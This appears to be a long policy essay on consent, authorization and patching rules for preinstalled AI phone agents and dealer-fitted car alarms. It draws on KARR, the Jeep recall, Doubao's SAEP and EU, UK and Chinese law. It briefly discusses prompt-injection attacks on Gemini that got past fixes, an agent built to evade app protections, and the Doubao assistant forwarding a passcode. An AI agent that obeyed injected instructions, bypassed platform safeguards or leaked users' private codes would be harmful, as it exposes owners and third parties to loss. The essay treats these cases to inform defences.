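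In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group on vehicle cybersecurity and updates set up a sub-group to develop approvals for components and "separate technical units", devices that have their own approval and can go into many vehicle models. An alarm is a natural candidate, but the group has not settled how far to apply the idea to Regulations 155 and 156. A carmakers' association has also submitted a paper on updates for multistage vehicles, which one company starts and another finishes, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. Both these vehicles and cars that pass through a dealer's workshop raise the question of who is responsible for software that the first company never saw.

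Ismail proposes a more direct solution, a law requiring dealers to remove such alarms at the sale unless the customer has agreed to keep the service and wants to pay for it. This puts the duty on the only company that knows which cars have the alarm. The drawback is the cost of removing wired-in units, but dealers could avoid it by using removable trackers like the Canadian ones. The law would therefore probably affect which devices dealers buy more than how much time their mechanics spend removing them. It would not help owners of cars already sold.

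A workable rule would give the equipment's maker the technical duties, such as testing, monitoring and repair, because a dealership can't run a security monitoring system for a product it didn't design. The seller would have to record what it installed, tell the buyer, and remove or permanently disable whatever the buyer declines. If the maker has no legal presence in the country, the importer or seller should take over its duties, because otherwise a regulator would have nobody to act against.

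### Agents that change without an update

The vehicle rules are written for software that changes when a company sends a new version to the vehicle. GB 44496 defines an over-the-air update as one that wirelessly transmits an update package to the vehicle. But much of an AI agent may run on the provider's servers, where the provider can replace the model without sending a package to the phone or car. The version number on the device then stays the same, the user confirms nothing, and the agent may misread requests that it handled correctly the day before.

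A rule for agents therefore has to cover changes to whatever the agent runs on, whether or not that is in the vehicle. Replacing the model should count as a change even when the agent's permissions and functions stay the same. Regulation 155 already has a suitable procedure. The maker notifies the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority either accepts it under the existing approval or orders further assessment. For agents, a new permission or a new kind of action should lead to a full assessment. A model replacement could go ahead after the provider has repeated a fixed set of tests and filed the results.

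The tests need many more than the ten injection tasks in the Tsinghua study. After 300 tasks without a failure, the provider can be about 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks. This result holds only for the kinds of task tested, and attackers will look for others, so the authority should regularly add new tasks and keep some secret.

Requiring official approval for every model update would be a mistake. Providers also replace models to fix security problems, and waiting for approval would leave users with the flawed version for longer.

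### Cost, paperwork and results

Carmakers mainly object that rules like these cost a lot and produce mostly documents. Regulation 155 gives that objection some support, since it requires carmakers to submit application documents in triplicate, keep supporting material available for at least ten years after production ends, renew their company certificate every three years, and file a report every year.

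Compliance can cost enough to end a product. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to redesign the car's electronics to meet the regulation. That may be good for security, since it took an old design off the market, but drivers lost a choice and the regulation did not make the Macans already on the road any safer. A large carmaker can spread the cost of one management system over millions of vehicles, while a small phone brand would have to spread it over far fewer devices. An agent rule could reduce this burden on small brands by setting lighter requirements for agents that can only set alarms than for agents that can spend money.

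The complaint about paperwork is partly fair. A company can have excellent documents and a badly designed product, and authorities test only a sample of the risks, sometimes together with the manufacturer. But a written risk assessment, which nobody had to produce for KARR, should catch flaws like its shared key, since the list of threats specifically includes poorly applied cryptography.

There is no good public evidence yet that the rules have reduced incidents. All new EU cars have needed approval only since July 2024, and most cars on the road are older than that. Fewer reported flaws might also only mean that fewer researchers were looking. The best data should be in the yearly reports carmakers send to the authorities, but Regulation 155 doesn't require anyone to publish them. A regulator drafting a rule for agents could avoid this problem by publishing the number of attacks, flaws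 and late repairs starting in the first year, and naming the companies where a fix is already available.

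## Setting a consent requirement

Neither the UN's vehicle rules nor China's require sellers to ask buyers whether they want a connected device in the car. China's update standard comes closest by requiring drivers to confirm each over-the-air update, but the equipment is already installed by then. A consent rule for preinstalled agents has to apply earlier and specify what happens if the buyer refuses or doesn't answer.

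### When to ask

Somebody could ask at the purchase, at first use, before each sensitive action, or at resale.

At purchase, the buyer can still pick another product, so a refusal could lose the seller the sale. But sales desks often treat declining a paid service as the answer to a separate question, whether the buyer wants the device active. When a KARR buyer turned down the paid service, nobody asked whether they wanted a live radio connected to the ignition, and the unit stayed active. A rule should make the seller ask the two questions separately.

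First use suits a phone better, because a setup screen can show the owner what the agent does. But people skip setup screens. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android's old practice of listing an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of online survey respondents got all three questions about its meaning right. Android now asks for particular permissions when an app needs them. A single consent screen for an agent that can operate almost anything on the phone would bring back the old problem in a worse form.

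Asking before each sensitive action gives the owner the most specific choice, because the screen shows details such as a payment's amount and payee. It is also the easiest kind of consent to overuse. In the Tsinghua tests, the Doubao assistant took about seven minutes on an average routine task, so an owner who has to stay with the phone and approve every step may as well do the task by hand. People also stop reading a question they see ten times a day.

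A short list of actions that always need confirmation would limit the number of prompts. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports a proposal that the lawyer Chi Cheng made at a Fudan University law seminar. The agent would handle routine errands, such as booking tickets and looking things up, while the owner would personally perform or separately confirm anything that disposes of assets or involves proof of identity. Messages to other people probably belong on the list too, since they can give away a verification code. The type of action should trigger the confirmation prompt, as Zhang's team recommended.

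Consent is often overlooked at resale, when a private seller may know nothing about the equipment. Wiping a phone before selling it happens to address this, because the next owner has to go through setup again. Owners don't usually do the equivalent for a dealer-installed alarm.

### Opt-in, opt-out and what a refusal does

Under opt-in, the agent stays off until the owner says yes. Under opt-out, it works until the owner says no.

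Opt-out consent seems unsuitable for hidden equipment because owners can't opt out of something they don't know about, and many KARR owners don't know they have it. Opt-out can help people who wouldn't turn a feature on themselves. An older person who struggles with a hospital's booking app might benefit most from an agent but be the least likely to find the setting that turns it on. An alarm that works from the first day also protects a buyer who would never have activated it.

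The choice is closer for a visible phone agent, though makers may lose fewer users to an opt-in requirement than they fear. *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨子山, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put AI phones at 53% of shipments in China, and adds that few buyers use the AI functions.

When an owner refuses an agent, the software can stay on the device or be removed. Leaving it there is easy and lets the owner change their mind, but the agent keeps its permissions, as on the Nubia M153. Removing it also removes those permissions, but other functions may suffer, as they did when one writer disabled AICore.

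A sensible compromise is to separate the agent from the parts it shares with the camera or the captions. If the owner refuses the agent, the shared parts can stay, but the agent loses its permission to read the screen and press buttons, and its connection to the provider's servers. The maker should list what else will stop working before the owner decides, because a vague warning such as "some features may be affected" will frighten people into agreeing.

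### Rights to remove preinstalled software

Article 6(3) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large platforms, already requires "gatekeepers" such as Google and Apple to let people easily uninstall any app on their operating systems. A gatekeeper can refuse only if the app is essential to the system or the device and nobody else could technically offer it as a separate product.

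An assistant like Gemini should fail that test, since several companies offer AI assistants as ordinary apps. Components that a maker calls essential, as Google does with AICore, are more difficult cases because the maker could build more and more of an agent into them.

The article also requires gatekeepers to let users change their default assistant. They must offer a choice of assistants at first use only if the European Commission has listed their own assistant in its formal decisions, and the first decisions, in September 2023, listed none. The removal right has still had some effect. Apple announced in August 2024 that it would let people in the EU delete Safari, Messages, Camera, Photos and the App Store, and the Commission closed its case against Apple under this article in April 2025.

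The more prominent European dispute is over adding assistants. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under Article 6(7) to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android functions that Gemini uses. Forrester points out that the Act mentions virtual assistants but not AI. Google replied that Android is already open and that further rules could harm privacy, security and innovation. Forrester's analyst accepts that owners should control their devices, but thinks people who install a random assistant should be responsible for the consequences. These concerns about adding an agent are reasonable, but they don't justify stopping an owner from deleting one, since deletion leaves fewer programs that can act on the phone.

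The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for people's control over their own devices, demands full removal without silent reinstallation. The ban on silent reinstallation matters because a reset or an update can restore a deleted system app.

Article 6(3) binds only gatekeepers, and neither Nubia nor a car dealer is one. China has a wider rule, under which the industry ministry and the internet regulator have since January 2023 required phone makers to let owners uninstall every preinstalled app except basic ones, such as settings, the camera, the dialler, text messages, the browser and the app store. If several apps do the same basic job, the maker can make only one of them impossible to uninstall. Makers must also take steps to stop anyone from replacing the operating system or adding apps between the factory and the buyer, which is when carriers and shops install their software.

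The list of basic apps doesn't include AI agents, so a Chinese owner should be able to delete one. But Honor builds its agent framework into its own version of Android, and regulators would have to decide whether a framework counts as an app. Both laws also apply only after the software is on the device. They give owners a right to opt out, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to delete.

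### Dual authorization in China

Over the past year, China's regulators, courts and companies have also considered whether an agent needs permission from the apps it operates as well as from its user. Requiring both is called dual authorization.

Dual authorization comes from disputes over data. 张颖 (2026), in *亚马逊赢得法院禁令*, traces it to an earlier Chinese rule of "triple authorization", under which users' data could move to another company only with the permission of the user, then the platform, then the user again. According to 杨子山, the first document to set out dual authorization for phone agents was an industry guideline on agents that work across the phone and the cloud, issued in December 2025, the month of the Doubao dispute. The agent also has to identify itself in a way the app can verify, and work through standard interfaces.

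In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) summarizes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists phone assistants first among its examples of agents and includes unauthorized actions among the risks. The sixth point of the Opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know and the final say.

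That point covers the user's permission but not the app's, so it supports dual authorization less than commentators sometimes suggest. It also doesn't assign specific actions to the three classes. A card payment could fall into either of the first two, and that choice determines whether an agent may ever make one.

A mandatory national standard may fill in the detail. 宜欣 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that the standards authority formally started work in July 2026 on basic security requirements for agents that serve the public, to turn broad principles into requirements that a laboratory can test. China Mobile is one of three lead drafters. Its own app has refused the Doubao assistant, so it has a stake in whether the standard gives apps a veto.

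Finance has moved faster. An industry standard from August 2026 bars agents from operating a financial app's screens without the institution's permission.

In the best-known court decision, dated 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the maker of an open-source agent to stop offering it for download, stop bypassing a platform's technical protections, and delete its tutorials and related data (浪潮不癫, 2026, *智能体第一案，判了什么*). The agent used Android's accessibility service to tap and type for its users. The court was not persuaded by the maker's defence that the software was open source and non-profit.

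杨子山 treats the order as judicial recognition of dual authorization. The order may be narrower than that, because it is interim and dealt with an agent that had evaded a platform's defences. A court might rule differently on an agent that works inside an app with no such defences.

On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry published a notice on devices sold with agents already installed, including phones, tablets and wearables. According to 周圆 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, it adds a risk assessment to the approval such devices need before they can connect to a network. Makers must also draw up a plan for any update to devices already in use, put it to experts and seek comments before offering the update to users. The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they accept agents. The headline of People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compares these measures to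 requiring the agent to get a licence before it starts work. 周圆's report doesn't mention how to treat an app that declares nothing, which was already the most disputed question.

### Thirty days of silence

In September, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) with the consumer version of the Doubao assistant. The protocol lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. A developer can forbid everything, or only certain operations such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026).

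Before the assistant acts, a policy module checks its identity, the phone's security rules, the app's declaration and the user's authorization. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫俊文, 2026) adds that the protocol places the limits in the operating system, so they don't depend on the agent following them, and that the system records each request and its result.

For 30 days from 14 September, the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and any others that had agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat a developer's silence as consent and gradually let the assistant operate those apps, in order of risk. Apps that had refused would remain off limits.

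By the deadline, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*, gives 155, probably because the outlets counted at different times or in different ways. Of Yicai Global's 151, Tencent owns 65, Alibaba 23, Kuaishou 14 and Meituan 11, which together make up about three quarters of the total. The rest include apps from two large banks and the three state telecoms companies, as well as DeepSeek and Kimi, AI apps that compete with Doubao.

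The list gives no reasons, but CCTV's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) suggests two: nobody has settled who is liable if an authorized agent is infected or leaks data, and the apps don't want to lose customers and traffic to another company's AI.

Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defended the protocol on practical grounds, telling CCTV that there are several million phone apps and that a standard declaration makes negotiating with them much easier. The declaration also gives platforms an alternative to treating every authorized agent as a malicious bot. But if apps must opt in, small developers may never do the work, leaving the agent able to use only the largest apps.

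Silence is also a poor sign of consent because there are so many apps. Even if there were only a million, 151 refusals would be about one in 6,600, and nobody can tell how many of the other developers had heard of the protocol. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who praised the protocol in general, doubted that the notice would reach small developers and asked who would compensate them for losses between the agent's first visit and their refusal. He wanted the agent to keep asking permission before it enters an app. A developer can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days, but that doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

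Sui Gang, who heads the security group 404 Lab, criticized the protocol more harshly, saying it settled a dispute with other companies and was never designed for security. He cited the protocol's statement that full enforcement of some limits depends on the system version.

Supporters compare SAEP to robots.txt, the file in which a website tells search engines what not to collect, but the comparison supports SAEP's declaration format better than its default of treating silence as permission. The web has worked with the same default in robots.txt for decades, but search engines mostly read public pages. The Doubao assistant works inside someone's logged-in account, where a mistake can spend money or delete things.

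Users also lost features as a result of the negotiations. 闫俊文 reports that on 14 September owners of the first Doubao phone found that the assistant would no longer order their taxis or takeaways. They had bought the phone largely for these features, and nobody asked them about the change.

### Whether the user's permission should be enough

Many Chinese law scholars think the user's consent should be enough. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that an agent only assists its user or carries out the user's instructions, so the legal effects belong to the user. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University warns that dual authorization would restrict users and make agents much more expensive to develop. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (China National Radio, 2026), an article from the business outlet Yicai, illustrates how odd the rule is with a flight search, where a user could lawfully press the search button but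 an agent that pressed it on the user's instructions would break the law.

The article finds support in a US lawsuit that Amazon brought against Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop on a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's systems because it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. In August the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order, reasoning that the customer is the one accessing Amazon and the agent is the customer's tool.

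The ruling gives the scholars only limited support. It came at an early stage of the case and concerned an anti-hacking law, which courts read narrowly because it carries criminal penalties. It does not settle whether an app may block agents by other means. China's revised unfair competition law, which the article favors over dual authorization, forbids companies from obtaining another company's data by evading its technical protections. An app that blocks agents technically could therefore have much of the control that a veto would give it.

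A better objection to relying on the user's permission is that it may not be very informed. 张颖 observes that users know the goal they gave the agent but can't foresee the steps it will take. If the law treats all those steps as the user's own, the user also bears the resulting losses. *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) reports that from 24 November 2026, the American bank Wells Fargo's customer agreement will treat an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer even when the agent exceeded the authority the customer meant to give it, unless the law provides otherwise. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University attributes the consequences to users only if the agent carried out their instructions accurately. Anyone who wants the user's permission to be sufficient should insist on that condition, because otherwise consent shifts losses to the person least able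 to prevent them.

A good rule would depend on who could be harmed. If an agent searches for flights or orders a taxi from the user's own account, only the user stands to lose much, so the user's permission should be enough. Requiring the app's permission makes more sense for payments, where the bank may share the loss, and for private chats, where the other people haven't agreed to anything. Most speakers at the Fudan seminar reached a similar view, though one, Li Shigang, warned that a vague exception for "major" interests would unsettle ordinary transactions. A fixed list of actions would avoid that problem.

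### A car with a dealer's alarm

When a dealer fits an alarm like KARR's to a new car on its lot, the dealer owns the car, so nobody else has anything to consent to yet.

A buyer then takes the car but declines the alarm, which changes the invoice but leaves the equipment as it was. A rule that only required the dealer to ask would allow this, while a rule that required removal after a refusal would have made the dealer take the unit out or permanently disable it before handing over the keys.

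Three years later the buyer sells the car privately. The new owner has no relationship with the dealer, so a duty to ask for consent again at resale would fall on the seller, who probably thinks the alarm is gone because they refused it. The duty could work only if a dealer handled the sale or a record of the equipment followed the car.

Finally, the new owner's daughter borrows the car, and one morning it won't start. Nobody would think to ask for her consent, because she isn't the owner. The same goes for a delivery driver in a company van. People like them are protected only if the unit is absent or doesn't work.

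Asking before each action could have helped if confirming meant pressing a button inside the car, as the alarm researchers suggested. That would have stopped a stranger outside.

### A phone with a built-in agent

The manufacturer signs the agent with its system key at the factory, so the agent has its permissions before anyone buys the phone. The buyer may choose the phone partly for the agent or for another feature, such as the camera, but the shop can't sell the phone without the agent.

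If the buyer declines the agent during setup on a phone like the M153, the agent's functions stay off but it keeps its permission to tap and type. An attacker who took over the agent's software would have that permission, and an update could turn the functions back on. If the system granted the permission only after the buyer agreed, an attacker would gain much less by taking over an agent the buyer had declined.

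Asking for consent during setup works better when a phone is resold than when a car is, because wiping the phone brings back the setup screens for the second owner. It fails if the seller doesn't wipe the phone, or if the reset restores and turns on an agent that the first owner had deleted.

The last person is a friend of the second owner. She has never heard of the agent, and she sends the owner a message about her health. The agent reads it off the screen while doing another task. She will not see a consent screen. She has some protection if her messaging app blocks the agent, though the app's developer may have blocked it more because of advertising than to protect her.

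### Which rule changes the outcome

| Consent rule | Car with a dealer's alarm | Phone with a built-in agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at purchase, but a refusal leaves everything in place | No change for anyone | Functions stay off, permissions remain |
| Off until the owner says yes, and a refusal removes the equipment or its powers | The buyer, the next owner and the borrower all get a car without a live unit | The agent can't act, and a takeover gains far less |
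| Right to uninstall later | Helps only an owner who knows about the unit | Helps most owners, if a reset doesn't bring the agent back |
| Confirmation of each sensitive action | A button inside the car would stop strangers outside it | Stops some wrong payments and messages, if prompts are few |
| Fresh consent at resale | Works only if someone records the equipment | Works when the seller wipes the phone |
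| The app's permission as well as the user's | Does not apply | Would have headed off most of the December 2025 dispute, and shields other people's chats in apps that refuse |

Opt-in with removal is the only rule that helps every owner in both cases, and with the car it also protects people nobody could have asked. A regulator who can get only one consent rule adopted should choose this one. Under it, a seller may not hand over a device with a working agent or remote command path unless the buyer has agreed to it separately from any payment. If the buyer declines or doesn't answer, the seller must remove the agent or command path, or take away its powers, at the seller's own expense.

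Consent is harder to handle when the owner agrees and later sells, at least for cars. It could expire after a year unless the owner renews it in the app, which would cover private sales without paperwork. But some owners will forget to renew and lose an alarm they wanted.

None of this helps the people who agreed to the alarm and kept it. Their units had the same shared key as everyone else's and needed to be repaired.

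## Setting a patching requirement

Many owners were never asked whether they wanted a preinstalled alarm or agent, but all owners depend on someone to repair it when a flaw is found. A patching rule must specify who makes the repair, how soon, and for how many years. It must also specify whether the repair installs automatically and how the company reaches owners who don't know they have the product. These last two points get the least attention, although they largely determine how many devices ever receive the repair.

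### KARR: 545 days and then a download

Yu and colleagues told KARR's maker about the alarm's flaw on 21 January 2025. The company met them soon afterwards and took some early steps to reduce the risk. It did not release the update for all affected cars until 20 July 2026, 545 days after the report and 20 days before the researchers were due to present at the DEF CON hacking conference. Dealers seem to have kept selling cars with the flawed unit during that time, since UC San Diego dates the vulnerable cars from 2017 to the time of its announcement.

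To install the update, someone has to download the KARR app and use it near the car, because the alarm connects to a phone by Bluetooth. Anyone can get the app, as Ismail notes, but people who never paid for the service have little reason to look for it. The other remedy is to remove the alarm, which means opening the dashboard and cutting wires.

Nobody has published how many owners have installed the update, so the percentages below are illustrative. If 10% of the 2.2 million cars get it, 1.98 million stay exposed, compared with 1.1 million at 50% and 220,000 at 90%. Even 50% looks optimistic. Malwarebytes reports the researchers' estimate that at least half of the owners never asked for the alarm, so reaching 50% would require nearly every owner who did to install the update.

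Counting car-days gives a rough idea of how much a patch's speed and reach each matter. A fleet of 2.2 million cars waiting 545 days accumulates about 1.2 billion car-days of exposure to a flaw the maker already knew about. If half the cars never get the update, they will add another 1.2 billion in about three years.

### The Jeep recall of 2015

The repair that followed the 2015 Jeep hack is better regarded, mostly with good reason, but it started just as slowly. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, told regulators that an outside security tester had found the weakness in January 2014. The company began putting improved software in some new cars in July 2014 but did not offer it to owners of older cars until 16 July 2015, about 18 months after the test.

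On 21 July a magazine described how researchers had taken control of a Jeep. The next day Sprint, the cars' mobile network provider, finished testing a block on the long-distance route into the cars, and it applied the block nationwide the day after. Owners didn't have to do anything. FCA US gave no reason why a block like this couldn't have come earlier. A rule should require such a reason, because temporary protection is often available well before a full repair.

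FCA US maintained that the weakness wasn't a safety defect in the legal sense, but at NHTSA's request it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners could download the software, visit a dealer, or wait for a USB drive in the post. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the company's figures for vehicles repaired, from which these shares follow:

| End of | Vehicles repaired | Share of those recalled |
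|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 537,305 | 37.9% |
| December 2015 | 967,732 | 68.3% |
| June 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% |
| September 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% |
| March 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

If the same share of KARR's cars were patched, only about 30,000 would remain exposed. But the Jeep figure may be too high, because the quarterly report doesn't explain how the company counted the USB drives it mailed, and some owners may never have plugged theirs in. The unexplained jump of 225,000 repairs in the summer of 2016 is another reason for caution. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) that it can't verify the numbers manufacturers submit.

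The agency checked whether the repair worked. Its closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, covers 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article. The agency found no confirmed hacking in any of them and concluded that the network block and the new software appeared to have removed the weaknesses.

FCA US had advantages that KARR's maker lacks. The recalled cars were at most about three years old, the company could find most of the owners, and attacks came through a mobile network whose operator could block them, which isn't possible with a Bluetooth signal from the next parking space.

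The Jeep case also shows that a patching deadline should run from the first credible report of a flaw. NHTSA (2026) reports that 79% of the vehicle recalls of 2021–2025 had a final remedy within about two months, but it counts from the day the manufacturer files the recall. By that measure, the Jeep repair was ready on the first day. A deadline that ran from the first credible report would have caught both the Jeep and the KARR delays.

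### Over the air or in the workshop

An over-the-air update spares the owner the trip to a workshop that most recalls still require, but in the United States a safety defect repaired this way still counts as a recall. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) therefore goes too far in arguing that such updates could have prevented all 189 software recalls it cites, which covered more than 13 million vehicles over five years.

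According to NHTSA, recalls with a full or partial over-the-air repair covered 4.4 million vehicles in 2025, about 15% of all vehicles recalled, and 6.8 million in 2024, or 23%. A few very large recalls cause most of the swings. In the first quarter of 2026, manufacturers could repair 15 of 39 software recalls over the air, but those 15 covered 82% of the affected vehicles, according to AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup*.

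The best available comparison of completion rates for over-the-air recalls and recalls in general is weak. AutoSoftToday, a trade tracker, puts completion at 95% or higher for over-the-air recalls and 60–80% for recalls in general. NHTSA's averages are consistent with the lower range, at 73.4% for vehicle recalls issued in 2024 and 62.1%, weighted by recall size, for the major manufacturers' recalls of 2018–2022. But NHTSA doesn't publish a separate rate for over-the-air repairs, and its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* cautions against comparing one recall with another.

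The cars' age probably explains part of the gap. Cars that can update over the air are mostly new, and owners of new cars usually get recalls done anyway. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the completion rate for younger vehicles at around 87%, so for them the gain from over-the-air updates may be closer to eight percentage points than to thirty. The gain could be much larger for a ten-year-old car whose owner no longer visits a dealer, provided the car can still connect. Many American cars lost their connection in 2022, when the mobile networks shut down 3G.

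### Finding owners who don't know

A recall of KARR units would count as an equipment recall, and these have much lower completion rates than vehicle recalls. NHTSA reports rates for equipment, tyres and child seats separately. None of the three reached 58% in any year from 2021 to 2024, and most of the yearly rates were below 30%. The main reason is that owners register their cars with the state but not the equipment attached to them.

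Recall letters don't work well even for cars. US law requires manufacturers to send them to owners by first-class mail. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its notices. In older recalls, the owner or address changes for up to 30% of unrepaired cars each year. Some owners who get a letter think it is a scam.

Letters from state motor-vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times those of manufacturers' letters alone, and one letter sent jointly with an insurer did 350% better than the manufacturer's usual mailings. Most of this evidence comes from the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and kill people, so an alarm flaw would probably get a weaker response. Even for the airbags, GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that reaching a repair rate of almost 80% took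 contact at least once a month, loan cars and mobile repairs. Australia got 99.9% of its affected cars repaired after refusing to register unrepaired ones. Such a ban would be hard to justify for an alarm flaw, and NHTSA points out that registration bans fall hardest on poorer households.

KARR's maker plans to notify owners through dealers, Ismail reports. Dealers can find a car's first buyer but often not its third. The motor-vehicle department has records of current owners but not of which cars have the alarm. Matching the alarms to current owners would take a list of the identification numbers of the cars in which dealers installed them, which a rule could require the installer to keep. California, where most of the cars were sold, has experience with such notices. It was one of four states in a federal programme that told owners about 9.5 million open recalls, of which nearly 2 million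 were repaired while the programme ran.

Without a recall, KARR owners get none of this help. Those who enter their VIN in NHTSA's recall lookup are unlikely to find a warning about the alarm.

Phone makers have a much easier job because they can put a notice on the screen or include the repair in a system update. A maker that can reach every phone to add an agent can't plausibly claim it is unable to reach them to repair one.

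### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act became law in late 2024 and covers most products with digital elements, including phones, smart speakers and separately sold software. Under the timetable as adopted, manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026, for both new products and those already on the market. The other duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, so someone who buys an agent phone this month benefits only from the reporting duty.

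From that date a manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. Where applicable, the updates must install automatically by default, and the owner must be able to postpone them or opt out. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must also keep security updates separate from updates that add functions. This separation would solve the problem of bundled updates under China's confirmation rule for cars.

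The support period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Five years would be too short for a car alarm. Dealers were already fitting KARR in 2017, so five years of support for the earliest units could have ended in 2022, more than two years before the researchers reported the flaw.

The reporting duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Since CISA had recorded no exploitation of the KARR flaw, a European maker in the same position could have left it unreported for all 545 days without breaking this duty. It would still have had to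 repair the flaw "without delay", but the Act doesn't define that phrase as a number of days.

The Act also makes it fairly clear who is responsible. The company that markets a product under its own name is the manufacturer and must take care over the parts it builds in, so the company whose brand is on an agent phone would be responsible for its security even if another company wrote the agent. An importer or shop that sells a product under its own brand, or substantially modifies it, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for its development. It is arguable whether ByteDance's servers would meet that test on a Nubia phone, but ByteDance may have its own duties as a software maker.

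Cars are largely outside the Act, because it excludes products covered by the EU's type-approval regulation for vehicle safety, which relies on the UN cybersecurity rules. The exclusion makes sense for a voice assistant that the carmaker built in. It is less clear whether it covers an alarm that a dealer adds, since the type-approval regulation also extends to components and separate units designed for vehicles. A regulator should settle this before a flaw turns up, because otherwise each authority could argue that the other is responsible for the alarm.

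### The UK's product security rules

The UK's rules for consumer connectable products, which have applied since 29 April 2024, require much less. A product may not have a universal default password. Its maker must publish a contact for security reports and state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. The maker chooses that period, and the rules set no deadline for fixing a flaw.

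The password ban does not cover KARR's shared key, because the regulations exclude cryptographic keys from their definition of a password. A maker could therefore comply with the ban and still use one key for a whole product line. An agent rule should cover any secret that, once found on one device, gives access to another.

A fleet buyer can still compare the published support period with how long the fleet keeps its phones. The buyer should also ask whether the period covers the agent, because a phone maker could keep updating the operating system after its contract with the agent's provider ends.

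### What a repair means for an AI agent

Replacing KARR's shared key with a sound alternative permanently fixes that vulnerability in a car, but few repairs to an AI agent are as lasting.

Some faults, such as a debugging connection left switched on, are in ordinary software that the phone maker can fix with a system update. Others are on the provider's servers. Google stopped the reported Gemini attacks 89 days after SafeBreach told it about them, apparently without asking owners to install anything. A server repair reaches people who don't know they have the agent and takes effect for everyone at nearly the same time. But nobody outside the company can see when the repair happened or whether a later change undid it. Providers should therefore publish a dated notice of each server repair, with a reference number that fleet managers can track.

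Poor judgement in the model is slower to fix. When the Doubao assistant forwarded a passcode it should have left out, there was no faulty line of code to correct. The provider could add a check for that case, or retrain or replace the model, which may improve one behaviour and worsen another. If the model runs on the phone, the new version may also be a download of several gigabytes, which an owner with a small data allowance may keep postponing.

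Prompt injection has no complete patch. Suppose a new filter stops 99 of 100 attempts. An attacker who sends one message to each of a million phones would still get past it on about 10,000 of them. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 different messages on one phone would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attacks face other obstacles, such as needing the owner to be talking to the assistant at the time, so these figures overstate the likely harm. But they show why a provider can't just report that it has "fixed" prompt injection.

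After a confirmed injection, a patching rule for agents should therefore require the provider to block the reported attack and test the fix against many variations, since SafeBreach got past Google's strengthened defences after an earlier fix. Until those variations fail, the provider should also restrict whatever action the attack led to. For instance, if a message can make an agent open a window, the agent shouldn't open windows while it is handling messages. This limit works even when the filter misses an attack.

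Android doesn't update disabled apps, so the requirement should also cover agents that owners have turned off. When an owner turns one back on, it should have to update before it can act.

### Can the update channel itself be trusted?

The main objection to automatic updates is that an attacker who takes over the update channel could compromise every device it serves. In 2018 attackers got into the update system of the computer maker ASUS and sent customers a tampered version of its preinstalled update tool. Kaspersky, which disclosed the attack in 2019, found the tampered version on more than 57,000 of its own users' computers. The attackers seem to have been targeting only about 600 specific machines.

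A mistake can do similar damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. For cars, the nearest example is Spireon's control panel, which an intruder could have used to change the software on trackers across the company's customer base.

The usual first defence is a digital signature, which lets the device reject an update that didn't come from the maker or was altered on the way. It did not protect ASUS's customers, because the tampered tool carried genuine ASUS signatures. Requiring two people in separate teams to approve each release makes such an attack harder, though not impossible.

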